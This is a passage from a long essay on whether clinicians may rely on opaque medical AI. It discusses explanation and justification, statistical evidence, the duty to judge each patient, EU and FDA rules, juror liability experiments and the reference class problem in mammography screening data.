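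Holm takes an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks removing both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, and lists the side effects. If she asks why this is more likely to work than a smaller operation, her clinician can say only that the system is accurate. Holm thinks this isn't enough for a decision that she and her clinician are supposed to make together. But he allows that clinicians may sometimes defer to a validated system where shared decision-making doesn't apply.

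Defenders of the validation view can reply that doctors and patients already share decisions about drugs such as lithium, whose mechanism is uncertain. The woman mainly lacks a comparison of the operations, including her chance of survival and the likely side effects with each. A well-tested black box could supply those figures without an explanation.

But the figures might rest on a mistake about her. For example, her record might wrongly list a genetic mutation, and the system might recommend removing both breasts because of it. She and her doctor could correct this more easily if they knew that the mutation had affected the recommendation. This is a good reason to want an explanation of the output, but it has more to do with catching errors than with sharing decisions.

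Holm also argues, as Durán and Jongsma do, that even an accurate output isn't enough to decide what to do, because the choice depends on the patient's values too. A patient called Hannah might reject a treatment because her religion forbids it. But this doesn't support the explanation view in particular, because an output with a perfect explanation would still leave out Hannah's values.

### What the patient is owed

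Muralidharan and colleagues base their argument on the patient's values. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and wants to live until her granddaughter is born in six months. Her physician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option. He consults an algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by the patient's health. It recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. Bob can't explain why, but he recommends it to Alice because studies show that patients do better on average with the algorithm's recommendations than with physicians' unaided judgement.

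Muralidharan and colleagues think Bob owes Alice more than this. A medical decision should fit the patient's values, because the same treatment can be good for one person and bad for another. Living six more months in suffering may be worthwhile for someone awaiting a birth but not for someone who has settled his affairs. The patient should also be able to see why the decision fits. A physician who has known a patient for thirty years might simply tell her which option is best. He may be right, and she may have excellent reason to believe him, but he has still taken over a decision that belongs to her. If so, even a perfectly reliable algorithm would fall short, because its reliability gives her reason to believe the advice but doesn't show her how it relates to what she cares about.

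Alice can't tell what the recommendation means for her. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would make her suffer severely, in which case she might change her mind. It may have predicted that she would die before the birth even with chemotherapy, which would remove her reason for having it. Or it may have taken no account of the birth.

One possible remedy is to enter patients' preferences into the algorithm. Muralidharan and colleagues object that no questionnaire of tolerable length would cover everything that might matter, and that preferences can change overnight, for instance when a daughter discovers she is pregnant.

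A better remedy would be to have the software forecast how long and how well Alice would live with each treatment, and let her weigh the options. They reply that systems such as Watson for Oncology already recommend treatments. They also suspect that purely factual outputs need justifying, but leave that question open. Their argument is therefore much stronger against opaque recommendations than against opaque findings. A flag on a mammogram is closer to a finding, because a woman's values don't affect whether she has cancer, though they do matter in deciding whether to recall her.

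### When medical theory and the algorithm disagree

The same three ethicists had already discussed a sharper conflict in *Three observations about justifying AI* (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2022). A patient is told that she is eligible for chemotherapy according to the best medical theories, but that a very reliable algorithm has ruled her ineligible. The ethicists think following the algorithm would be unjust in some cases like this. The algorithm may have considered only whether chemotherapy would prolong her life, even though the treatment would improve the life she has left.

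Their other reason is that a decision may be poorly grounded in evidence if nobody can connect it to the facts about this patient, even though the algorithm is usually right. They compare this to serving a guest a glass that one has good reason to believe contains petrol, which is wrong whatever is in it.

A reliabilist would answer that a track record is also evidence, and that ignoring it could be reckless. But the relevant record is how often the algorithm is right when it contradicts theory, which can differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose an algorithm judges eligibility correctly for 950 of 1,000 patients, theory does so for 910, and they disagree on 100. One of them must be right in each disagreement, so the algorithm's lead of 40 means that it is right in 70 of those cases and theory in 30. The algorithm is therefore 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate when it contradicts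 theory. That still favours the algorithm, but a doctor with specific knowledge of the patient could more easily have good grounds for rejecting its output than if the figure were 95%.

*Epistemic authority and medical AI* takes a firmer line, arguing that AI can't be an authority to which doctors defer because medicine looks for causes while AI finds correlations. This seems too strong, given how often doctors have had to rely on trials when they didn't know the cause. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that medical knowledge is incomplete and that rejecting every output that lacks a plausible justification would tend to make decisions worse. They still value understanding, because a physician who understands an illness can cope when something unexpected happens, whereas a black box may be reliable only in familiar conditions.

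They think it would help in some cases for the doctor to describe both options and let the patient choose. But an unconscious patient can't choose, and many others are poorly placed to judge a new technology. Asking patients would also make no sense when doctors must decide which of two patients to treat first.

### Explaining an output and showing that a decision is right

An accurate explanation of an output can make a good decision look bad. In another example from Muralidharan and colleagues, an algorithm recommends palliative care for a man named Hal largely because he plays badminton. Its training data happened to link badminton with cases where palliative care was the better choice. If Hal learns this, he may reject the advice and have chemotherapy. Yet palliative care may well be right for him, because he loves food and chemotherapy would give him six more months of life with nausea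 and mouth sores.

They propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, in which a second program writes arguments for the recommendation. These arguments aren't meant to describe how the first program reached it. The physician checks them against the medical facts, and the patient compares them with her values. In Alice's case, one argument might be that six extra months aren't worth the discomfort. Alice could answer that they are worth it to her, and she and Bob would then reject the recommendation.

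Hal's output explanation is still useful in this example, because it helps him decide how much weight to give the software. He learns from it that the recommendation is weak evidence about his own case, unless badminton really does indicate something about how chemotherapy would affect him. A justification helps him decide what to do, and once he has a sound argument that starts from his illness and his love of food, he could follow it without the algorithm.

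The second program could also write a persuasive argument for a wrong recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues rely on physicians to catch the error, which may be optimistic.

The reasons doctors give may not be their actual reasons, which is a serious objection to Holm's view. If a patient may rely on an experienced doctor who can't say accurately why she suspected cancer, it is hard to see why the software's output needs an accurate explanation. Holm could answer that the doctor, unlike the software, is responsible for the decision and can respond to questions about it. This supports keeping a doctor involved, but it doesn't show that she needs to know why the software produced its output.

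The objection only slightly weakens the demand for a justification. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes the reasons that explain why someone acted from the reasons that make the action right. If a doctor gives Alice a sound argument for chemotherapy, the argument remains sound even if a hunch first persuaded the doctor.

### The argument from statistical evidence

Another argument, from the philosophy of law, would apply even if everyone agreed about the patient's values. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue one spectator about whom nothing else is known. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which should meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet it seems wrong to hold him liable, even if only ten people paid and the probability is 99%. If that probability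 were enough, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the ten who had paid.

*Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) begins with a similar criminal case. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack and kill a guard, and there is no evidence about which prisoner did not take part. Most people would not convict Hank, one of the prisoners, on the 99% alone. But they would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, even though his guilt is less probable in that case. The statistics make his guilt probable enough, so they must lack something else.

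Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* suggests that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the case. In the paper's example, a wildly driven taxi causes Mrs Smith to crash, and her only evidence against the Red Cab Company is that it operates, say, 60% of the taxis in town. That share would be the same whichever company's taxi had been on her road. If a court found against Red Cab on this evidence and was right, it would be right by luck, and MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the paper identify that luck as the injustice. A witness's report of seeing a red taxi is different, because the taxi itself would have caused the report.

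The philosopher Martin Smith offers another diagnosis, based on what he calls *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given the evidence, the claim being false would need more explanation than it being true. If the eyewitness is wrong about Hank, there must be some explanation, such as poor light or a lie. If Hank turns out to be the innocent prisoner, nothing needs explaining, since one of the hundred prisoners had to be innocent. Other philosophers ask whether the evidence would still exist if the claim were false (*sensitivity*), or whether someone relying on it could easily have been wrong (*safety*).

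Holm applies these ideas to algorithms. One of his examples is a system that examines images of diabetic patients' retinas for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. His argument runs as follows:

1. Having the disease is what qualifies a patient for an examination by a specialist.
2. Whoever allocates the examinations must therefore have a justified belief about whether a patient has it.
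3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify such a belief.
4. The algorithm's score is purely statistical. If Harry scores 2 out of 10, this means only that two in ten patients with images like his have the disease.
5. So nobody should allocate examinations on the basis of the score alone.

The argument covers only decisions made without other evidence, so it wouldn't apply to MASAI, where a radiologist read every image. Holm extends the argument to clinical tools in *Data-driven decisions about individual patients* (2023), and suggests it may call for "a radical rethinking" of how medicine uses statistical evidence in general.

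### From blame to diagnosis

Step 4 is doubtful for software that reads images. When a tumour shows on a woman's mammogram, it helps to cause the pattern in the image, which causes the score. Thomson finds this kind of causal connection in the eyewitness's report but not in Red Cab's share of the taxis. The eyewitness also has a known error rate, since 95 in 100 of her reports are true, so having such a rate doesn't make evidence purely statistical. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, likewise argue that some probabilities computed by software are more than bare statistics. A risk score calculated only from a woman's age and postcode would be closer to the taxi case, because it would be the same whether or not she had a tumour.

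The argument is stronger against the all-clear than against the flag, because most of the confidence in an all-clear comes from the rarity of cancer among screened women, which is a fact about the group. The woman is a little like someone with a lottery ticket, who can be almost certain that it will lose but doesn't know that it will.

Step 2 is harder to defend in medicine. Holm adapts it from Lara Buchak's work on blame. Suppose someone stole a phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were, and men steal phones ten times as often as women. The owner still can't reasonably blame Jake. We blame people for what they did, in proportion to how bad it was, so we must first settle whether they did it.

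A radiologist can justify recalling a woman without believing that she has cancer, since the purpose is to find out and the radiologist isn't accusing her of anything. Doctors also prescribe preventive drugs based on population rates, and some women with a high genetic risk choose to have healthy breasts removed. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes an "ordinary evidence model", in which a doctor can use an AI's probability as she would use any other measurement or research result.

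Holm could say that a woman qualifies for recall by having a high risk of cancer. But then a rate is the sort of evidence the radiologist needs, and step 3 is no longer an obstacle. The argument is more persuasive when a decision denies someone help. If Harry is sent home for a year and does have retinopathy, he can complain that he needed a specialist and didn't get one. Even so, the simplest form of his complaint is that a two-in-ten chance of a blinding disease was too high to ignore, which is an objection to the threshold, not to the use of statistics.

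Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also raised a general objection to such arguments in law. They ask whether you would rather your children lived under a legal system whose verdicts rest on better kinds of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Most of us would choose the second, and a patient would surely prefer the screening programme that misses fewer cancers. Similarly, *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings* accepts that theories of knowledge may explain why courts distrust statistics but denies that they can justify that distrust.

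Holm replies that a procedure needs more than accuracy to be legitimate. But he finds it "hard to accept" that his argument would rule out automated eye screening where specialists are scarce. He concludes that the argument gives only a *pro tanto* reason against relying on statistics, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. In screening, a substantial gain in accuracy would normally outweigh it.

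### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong output

One argument for explanations is that they might show a clinician that a particular output is wrong. This argument doesn't depend on what patients are owed or on the theory of statistical evidence. A doctor who learnt that the pneumonia network had lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because he had asthma would probably have become suspicious. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly expect trained physicians to recognise a bad justification, and they regard a bad justification as good evidence that the algorithm has gone wrong.

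This works only if explanations look odd more often when outputs are wrong, and if clinicians notice. It also depends on how often correct outputs have odd explanations, like the one about badminton. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs are wrong, and the explanation looks odd for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 correct ones. Then only 40 of the 135 odd explanations, about 30%, come with wrong outputs. A clinician who reversed all 135 outputs would correct 40 errors and introduce 95, leaving 105 errors instead of 50. If she instead ordered a further test for those 135 patients, she might catch most of the 40 errors without introducing many new ones.

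Researchers have to measure the actual numbers, because they can't be established by philosophical argument. This means showing clinicians right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and recording which ones they accept.

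## The view that the clinician must judge each patient, and the rules that require it

On the third view, the radiologist may use a flag that nobody can explain, but only as one finding among several. A good trial makes the flag stronger evidence, but she still has to weigh it with whatever else she knows about the woman and reach a decision she can defend as her own.

### Where the duty to judge comes from

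In 1996, David Sackett and colleagues wrote *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't* to answer critics who feared that doctors would have to treat patients by recipe. They defined evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. They argued that research can inform a clinician's expertise but can't replace it, because it takes expertise to decide whether the research applies to a particular patient at all. They also warned that doctors who ignore research soon fall out of date.

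Sackett and colleagues had trials in mind, which report averages. An AI output is already about one patient, but it may not fully apply the evidence to her, because the software can use only the data it receives. In MASAI, radiologists recalled some women for symptoms the women had reported, which software that analyses images cannot access.

Holm calls clinicians "epistemologically responsible" because they have to fit the output into a fuller picture of the patient. They must therefore be able to defend what they believe about her as well as what they do. Holm concludes that they need explanations. Someone who holds the third view can accept this responsibility without accepting his conclusion, since a doctor can often defend a belief with evidence independent of the software.

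Another argument is that somebody must answer for mistakes. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that AI systems "do not act, but behave", and that only actions can have reasons behind them. They conclude that the physician must make her own diagnosis even if a system is more likely to be right, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a wrong one. But it seems that the hospital that chose the tool, or the company that sold it, could answer for its errors, much as institutions compensate patients injured by drugs. A better reason to give the clinician the duty is that she can examine and talk to the patient, and act on what she learns.

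### How to weigh an output with other evidence

There is a precise way to treat an output as one piece of evidence. In the clinic described earlier, the tool flags 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so a flag is nine times as common among the infected. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the doctor should multiply her earlier odds by nine:

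odds after the flag = 9 × odds before the flag

Suppose one patient's history and symptoms suggest a 50% chance of infection, or odds of 1 to 1. The tool's flag raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Another patient seems well and has only a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. The same flag raises the odds to 9 to 49, or about 16%. A doctor who treats patients whose probability is above 20% will treat the first and not the second. She can judge each patient this way without examining how the tool works.

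The calculation is correct only if the output adds to what she already knew. If she and the tool both relied on the patient's fever, multiplying by nine counts the fever twice. A radiologist and an image-reading program use the same mammogram, so when both flag possible cancer, the case for cancer is weaker than if they had used separate evidence. The doctor also needs a sensible starting probability, and London's complaint that clinicians overrate their own predictions applies to this estimate too.

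### The AI as a second opinion

Doctors already weigh someone else's judgement against their own when they ask for a second opinion. Either the patient or the physician can request one, and in German breast screening the rules require one automatically. Kempt and Nagel consider whether an AI system that can produce a complete diagnosis from the evidence the physician has could take the second doctor's place.

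When two equally qualified physicians disagree about the same evidence, which philosophers call peer disagreement, each has a reason to be less confident. The physician in charge needs a justification to dismiss her colleague's opinion, but she can discuss it with him. One may persuade the other, or they may decide they need another test.

Software won't respond to a clinician's reasons, and if she adjusted its settings until it agreed with her, it would no longer be a check on her diagnosis. According to Kempt and Nagel, she can't ignore the system's output, because the system is accurate, but she has no way to refute it, so the burden of proof falls on her. They doubt that explanation programs would relieve her of that burden, because she would read her own assumptions into the explanations, as with heat maps.

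Their solution is the *rule of disagreement*. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's initial diagnosis, another physician must give a second opinion. If the AI confirms her diagnosis, she needs to do nothing more. The hospital saves a second doctor's time whenever the AI and the physician agree, and people still resolve the disagreements.

The physician has to make her own diagnosis before seeing the system's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that a physician who saw the system's diagnosis first could "reverse-engineer" her own to fit it. They suggest designing software that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis, and they rely on physicians' professional ethics as well.

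The rule does not catch errors that the physician and the system share. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the physician misses 20 of them and the system misses 15. If they miss different patients, they disagree about 35, and a second physician sees all 35. If the system's 15 misses are all among the physician's 20, they disagree about only five, and the other 15 patients go home with a wrong diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a physician has to justify agreeing with a system as well as contradicting it.

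Breast screening has much of this overlap, since MASAI's software often gave less than its top score to cancers that radiologists also missed. But MASAI didn't follow the rule of disagreement, because the software's score determined the number of readers whether or not the first radiologist disagreed with it.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use a treatment case to raise further problems. A stable 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. A hypothetical AI system, assumed to be well tested, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. Clinical guidelines allow either choice.

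Waiting for a second doctor could harm this patient, because the treatment works only if it starts promptly. The second doctor might also prefer a third treatment, leaving three recommendations to choose from. Kempt and Nagel designed their rule for diagnoses, so testing it on a choice of treatment is a little unfair, but delay would also be a problem with an urgent diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues think that neither Dr Parker nor the system has to win. The system compares the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker has heard the patient's own account. The system's recommendation might lead her to reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. That may be sensible, but she would still have to justify it on its merits, because a compromise isn't automatically safer. A short course may be too little if the clot needs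 full treatment, and it exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit if the clot needs none.

### Whether a clinician can judge an output she cannot check

A duty to judge seems pointless if the clinician can't tell a right output from a wrong one. Suppose 900 of a tool's 1,000 yes-or-no outputs are right, and a doctor reverses 100 of them on hunches unrelated to where the errors are. About 90 of those 100 will have been right and ten wrong, so correct decisions fall from 900 to about 820. She would have done better to accept every output, but then her judgement would have contributed nothing.

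The duty may also be unfair to the clinician, because she takes the blame for errors she couldn't have caught. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One reply is that the clinician must judge each patient and can use evidence the tool never received. In the Bayesian example, the patient who seemed well had a low probability of infection whatever had caused the flag. A radiologist can compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and she may know about a lump or a family history of breast cancer. She can also notice when a patient differs from the people in the software's tests.

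The clinician can also order a further test instead of reversing the output, as she can when an explanation looks odd. With an accurate test, even the doctor with the useless hunches would have made 910 correct decisions. Further tests have drawbacks, and in breast screening the further test is the recall that healthy women would like to avoid. But requiring her to check again when in doubt is much less dangerous than requiring her to overrule the output.

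The clinician's responsibility can also be limited. She controls whether she reads the image before looking at the software's marks, whether the patient's record is correct, and whether anyone follows up a worrying symptom, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for these things. Blaming her for an error that no careful colleague would have noticed is unreasonable.

The objection still holds when software detects a pattern that no human can see and the clinician knows nothing else relevant about the patient. She can then only decide whether to rely on the tool's record, which is what she would do under the validation view. In other cases the duty to judge each patient requires more than this, though only experiments can show whether clinicians who override a tool do better than chance.

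### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of the third view into law. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before it goes on the market. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Those people must also be able to override or reverse the output and, in a clause that Pozzi and colleagues quote, "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system".

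This lets a clinician reject an output but doesn't specify when she should. The Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't require those people to judge every patient independently, and the design duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A system could therefore meet Article 14 in full even if the radiologist using it agreed with every flag.

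Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems. A person can ask for one if an organisation relied on such a system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. This is closer to a justification of the decision than to an account of which features produced the output.

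But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under a separate provision, because it is a medical device. So a woman recalled by a radiologist after the software flags her scan would normally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. She may have rights under data protection law or national laws on patients' rights.

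Article 14's duties don't yet apply to medical devices either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products of this kind until 2 August 2028.

### What the FDA's test is for

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software depends partly on whether a clinician can judge its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images.

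The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support describes what a professional needs for such a review. She should be able to find out what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how it works (in plain language), what data its developers used, and how well it did in testing. She should also learn whether any of this patient's data were missing or unusual. Most of this information is about the model and its track record, and only the last item is about the individual patient.

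Before the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, it expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The independent review condition remains because Congress put it in the statute.

Under American law, developers may sell software without asking the FDA if a professional can check its reasoning. This resembles the explanation view, since the professional is the safeguard. If she can't check the reasoning, the software is a device and the FDA has to assess it, which resembles the validation view. Mammography software is always a device because it analyses images, so the test of independent review doesn't help a radiologist decide about a single flag.

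### Who answers for the decision

Professional bodies are clearer about who is responsible for a decision than about how to make it. North American and European radiology societies wrote in a joint 2019 statement that radiologists will remain "ultimately responsible for patient care". The American Medical Association recommended in 2024 that, with few exceptions, a human who can override the AI should take part in medical decisions. The World Health Organization also recommended in its 2021 guidance that clinicians be able to override AI systems.

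Pozzi and colleagues object that rules of this kind allow people to overrule a system "when necessary" but do not specify when that is. Overruling can also do harm, as at the British theme park Alton Towers in 2015, where five people suffered serious injuries on the Smiler rollercoaster after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues chose this example from outside medicine because they found little documentation of patients harmed in this way.

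Physicians seem to accept that the decision is theirs. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes interviews with ten physicians about AI tools. One said, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me." All ten worried about physicians relying on a system without thinking critically about the diagnosis, which could amount to negligence. One was unsure how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation might affect a later lawsuit.

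A physician in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) had testified in a malpractice case involving a doctor who departed from professional guidelines after consulting a colleague. The physician thought that departing from guidelines on an AI's advice would carry the same legal risk. If so, the law would treat the AI much as the third view does, as an opinion that the doctor may consult but can't use as a defense.

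### How jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Experiments with members of the public suggest that jurors might be more lenient than this towards doctors who follow an AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They analysed the answers of 1,356; most of the people they excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The physician either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

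Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. The average ratings follow a simple pattern when arranged by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | Physician followed the AI | Physician rejected the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
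| Difference | 0.68 | 0.68 | |

Following the AI's advice raised the physician's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by less, 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice (5.09) than to give the standard dose against it (4.55), though this difference was small relative to the spread of the ratings.

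*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults. The four averages were in the same order, but the differences were smaller. Following the AI added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before, and giving the standard dose added only 0.29. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) its advice were statistically equivalent by the researchers' criterion. The researchers regard the result as a replication, which it is for the overall pattern but not for the size of the effect of following the AI.

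They also tested 248 physicians from four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, these physicians rated accepting it at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, their ratings of accepting and rejecting it did not differ significantly. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the preference for a colleague who follows the AI's standard advice. This preference is easy to defend, however, because the physician who rejected that advice gave an unusual dose that neither the AI nor the guidelines supported.

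Missed findings on scans are closer to breast screening. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises an experiment on them that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learnt the AI's error rates.

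| What participants learnt about the AI (brain bleed) | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's correct flag made participants much more likely to find against her. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

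The *false omission rate* is the share of a tool's all-clears that are wrong (one minus the negative predictive value). Hearing this rate made participants more lenient towards radiologists. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise think of AI as magic that never fails, and says that those who know it makes errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. Leniency is harder to justify when the radiologist agreed with a wrong all-clear, because if she knew that some all-clears are wrong, she had more reason to look carefully herself.

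The same group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

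Participants may have given the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice or for forming her own opinion first, and the experiment can't separate the two. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. The result still favours the order of work that Kempt and Nagel recommend, in which the physician commits to a judgment before the system gives its output. MASAI's radiologists similarly read each image before looking at the software's marks, although they could already see the scores.

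### Whether liability rewards good judgement

In all these experiments, something had gone wrong for the patient. This is realistic, because people seldom sue a doctor who has done them no harm, but it means that juries don't see cases in which a doctor rejected a wrong recommendation and the patient did well.

Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 AI flags because she thinks each patient has a 2% chance of disease, and two of the 100 turn out to have it. If her threshold for further testing was 5%, she judged every case correctly, and 98 people avoided tests they didn't need. But the other two can sue, and each can show the jury a flag she dismissed. If she had followed all 100 flags, she would have found both cases, and the 98 unnecessary tests would have been much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

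Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the incentive to agree with AI in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays for them. *Explainability matters* (2025) also describes following the AI as the legally safer choice.

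Hindsight makes the problem worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observes that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI's mark on the image shows jurors exactly where to look, and proves that the AI had pointed out the abnormality to the radiologist at the time.

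Uniformly raising or lowering liability may not lead physicians to use AI when it is likely to be right about the patient. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which physicians use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear lawsuits. When liability is high, they use it too much, because the threat of lawsuits leads the developer to make the software more accurate.

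When jurors in these experiments assigned liability, they rewarded agreement with the tool more than good judgement, but they gave some credit for judgement they could see. If a radiologist records her own reading before she opens the AI's result, and records her reasons for dismissing a flag, a jury can assess more than the outcome. The jury also needs to know the flag's predictive value. Screening found cancer in only about one in 14 women with the top score in MASAI, so a radiologist who dismissed that score would usually have been right.

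## Which group's error rate applies to this patient

Among all the women with a top score in MASAI, one in 14 had cancer. A radiologist usually knows more about a woman than her score, such as her age and whether she has had a mammogram before. Each of these facts puts her in a different group, with a different cancer rate.

### One patient, several rates

In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) compared AI-supported double reading with ordinary double reading among 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites, with 260,739 women in the AI group. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the researchers adjusted the results for differences between the groups. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7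 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

Dividing cancers by recalls gives the predictive value of a recall for several kinds of women in the AI group.

| Women in the AI group | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Predictive value of a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 37.4 | 18% |
| First screening | 9.3 | 94.9 | 10% |
| Later screening | 6.2 | 25.8 | 24% |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 13% |
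| Aged 60 to 69 | 7.9 | 28.5 | 28% |
| Dense breasts | 7.4 | 47.1 | 16% |
| Non-dense breasts | 6.3 | 32.1 | 20% |

Among recalled women in their sixties, 28% had cancer, compared with 10% of women recalled after a first screening. The second rate is presumably lower because radiologists had no earlier images to compare and so raised more false alarms. A 64-year-old woman recalled after her first screening belongs to both groups, and Eisemann and colleagues don't report a rate for women in their sixties who are new to screening.

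A *reference class* is the group of patients whose observed rate someone uses as the probability for one patient. The *reference class problem* arises when a patient belongs to several groups with different rates, none of which contains the others, and there are no good figures for people who belong to all of them. Philosophers disagree about whether the woman also has an *individual probability*, which would belong to her rather than to a group and which the group rates would estimate. Even if she has one, nobody can observe it.

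The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and asked whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, there. Venn concluded that we can't decide without further data. He was right, because the rates in two groups may be compatible with any rate among people who belong to both. Say 1,000 people have trait A, and 200 of them have a disease, while 1,000 people have trait B, and 20 of them have the disease. If ten people have both traits, all ten could have the disease, or none of them, and the two group rates would still be 20% and 2%. Cohen's rodeo case has the same weakness, since the spectator might also belong to some group that mostly paid.

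### Rules for choosing the group

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its standard form in 1949, proposed using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics. This is sensible when one group lies inside another. If we know the rate for women in their sixties and the rate for all women, we should use the first for a woman of 64. But "women in their sixties" is neither narrower nor broader than "women at their first screening", so we can't use the rule to choose between 28% and 10%. Reichenbach thought that in such cases we have to collect figures on people who belong to both groups.

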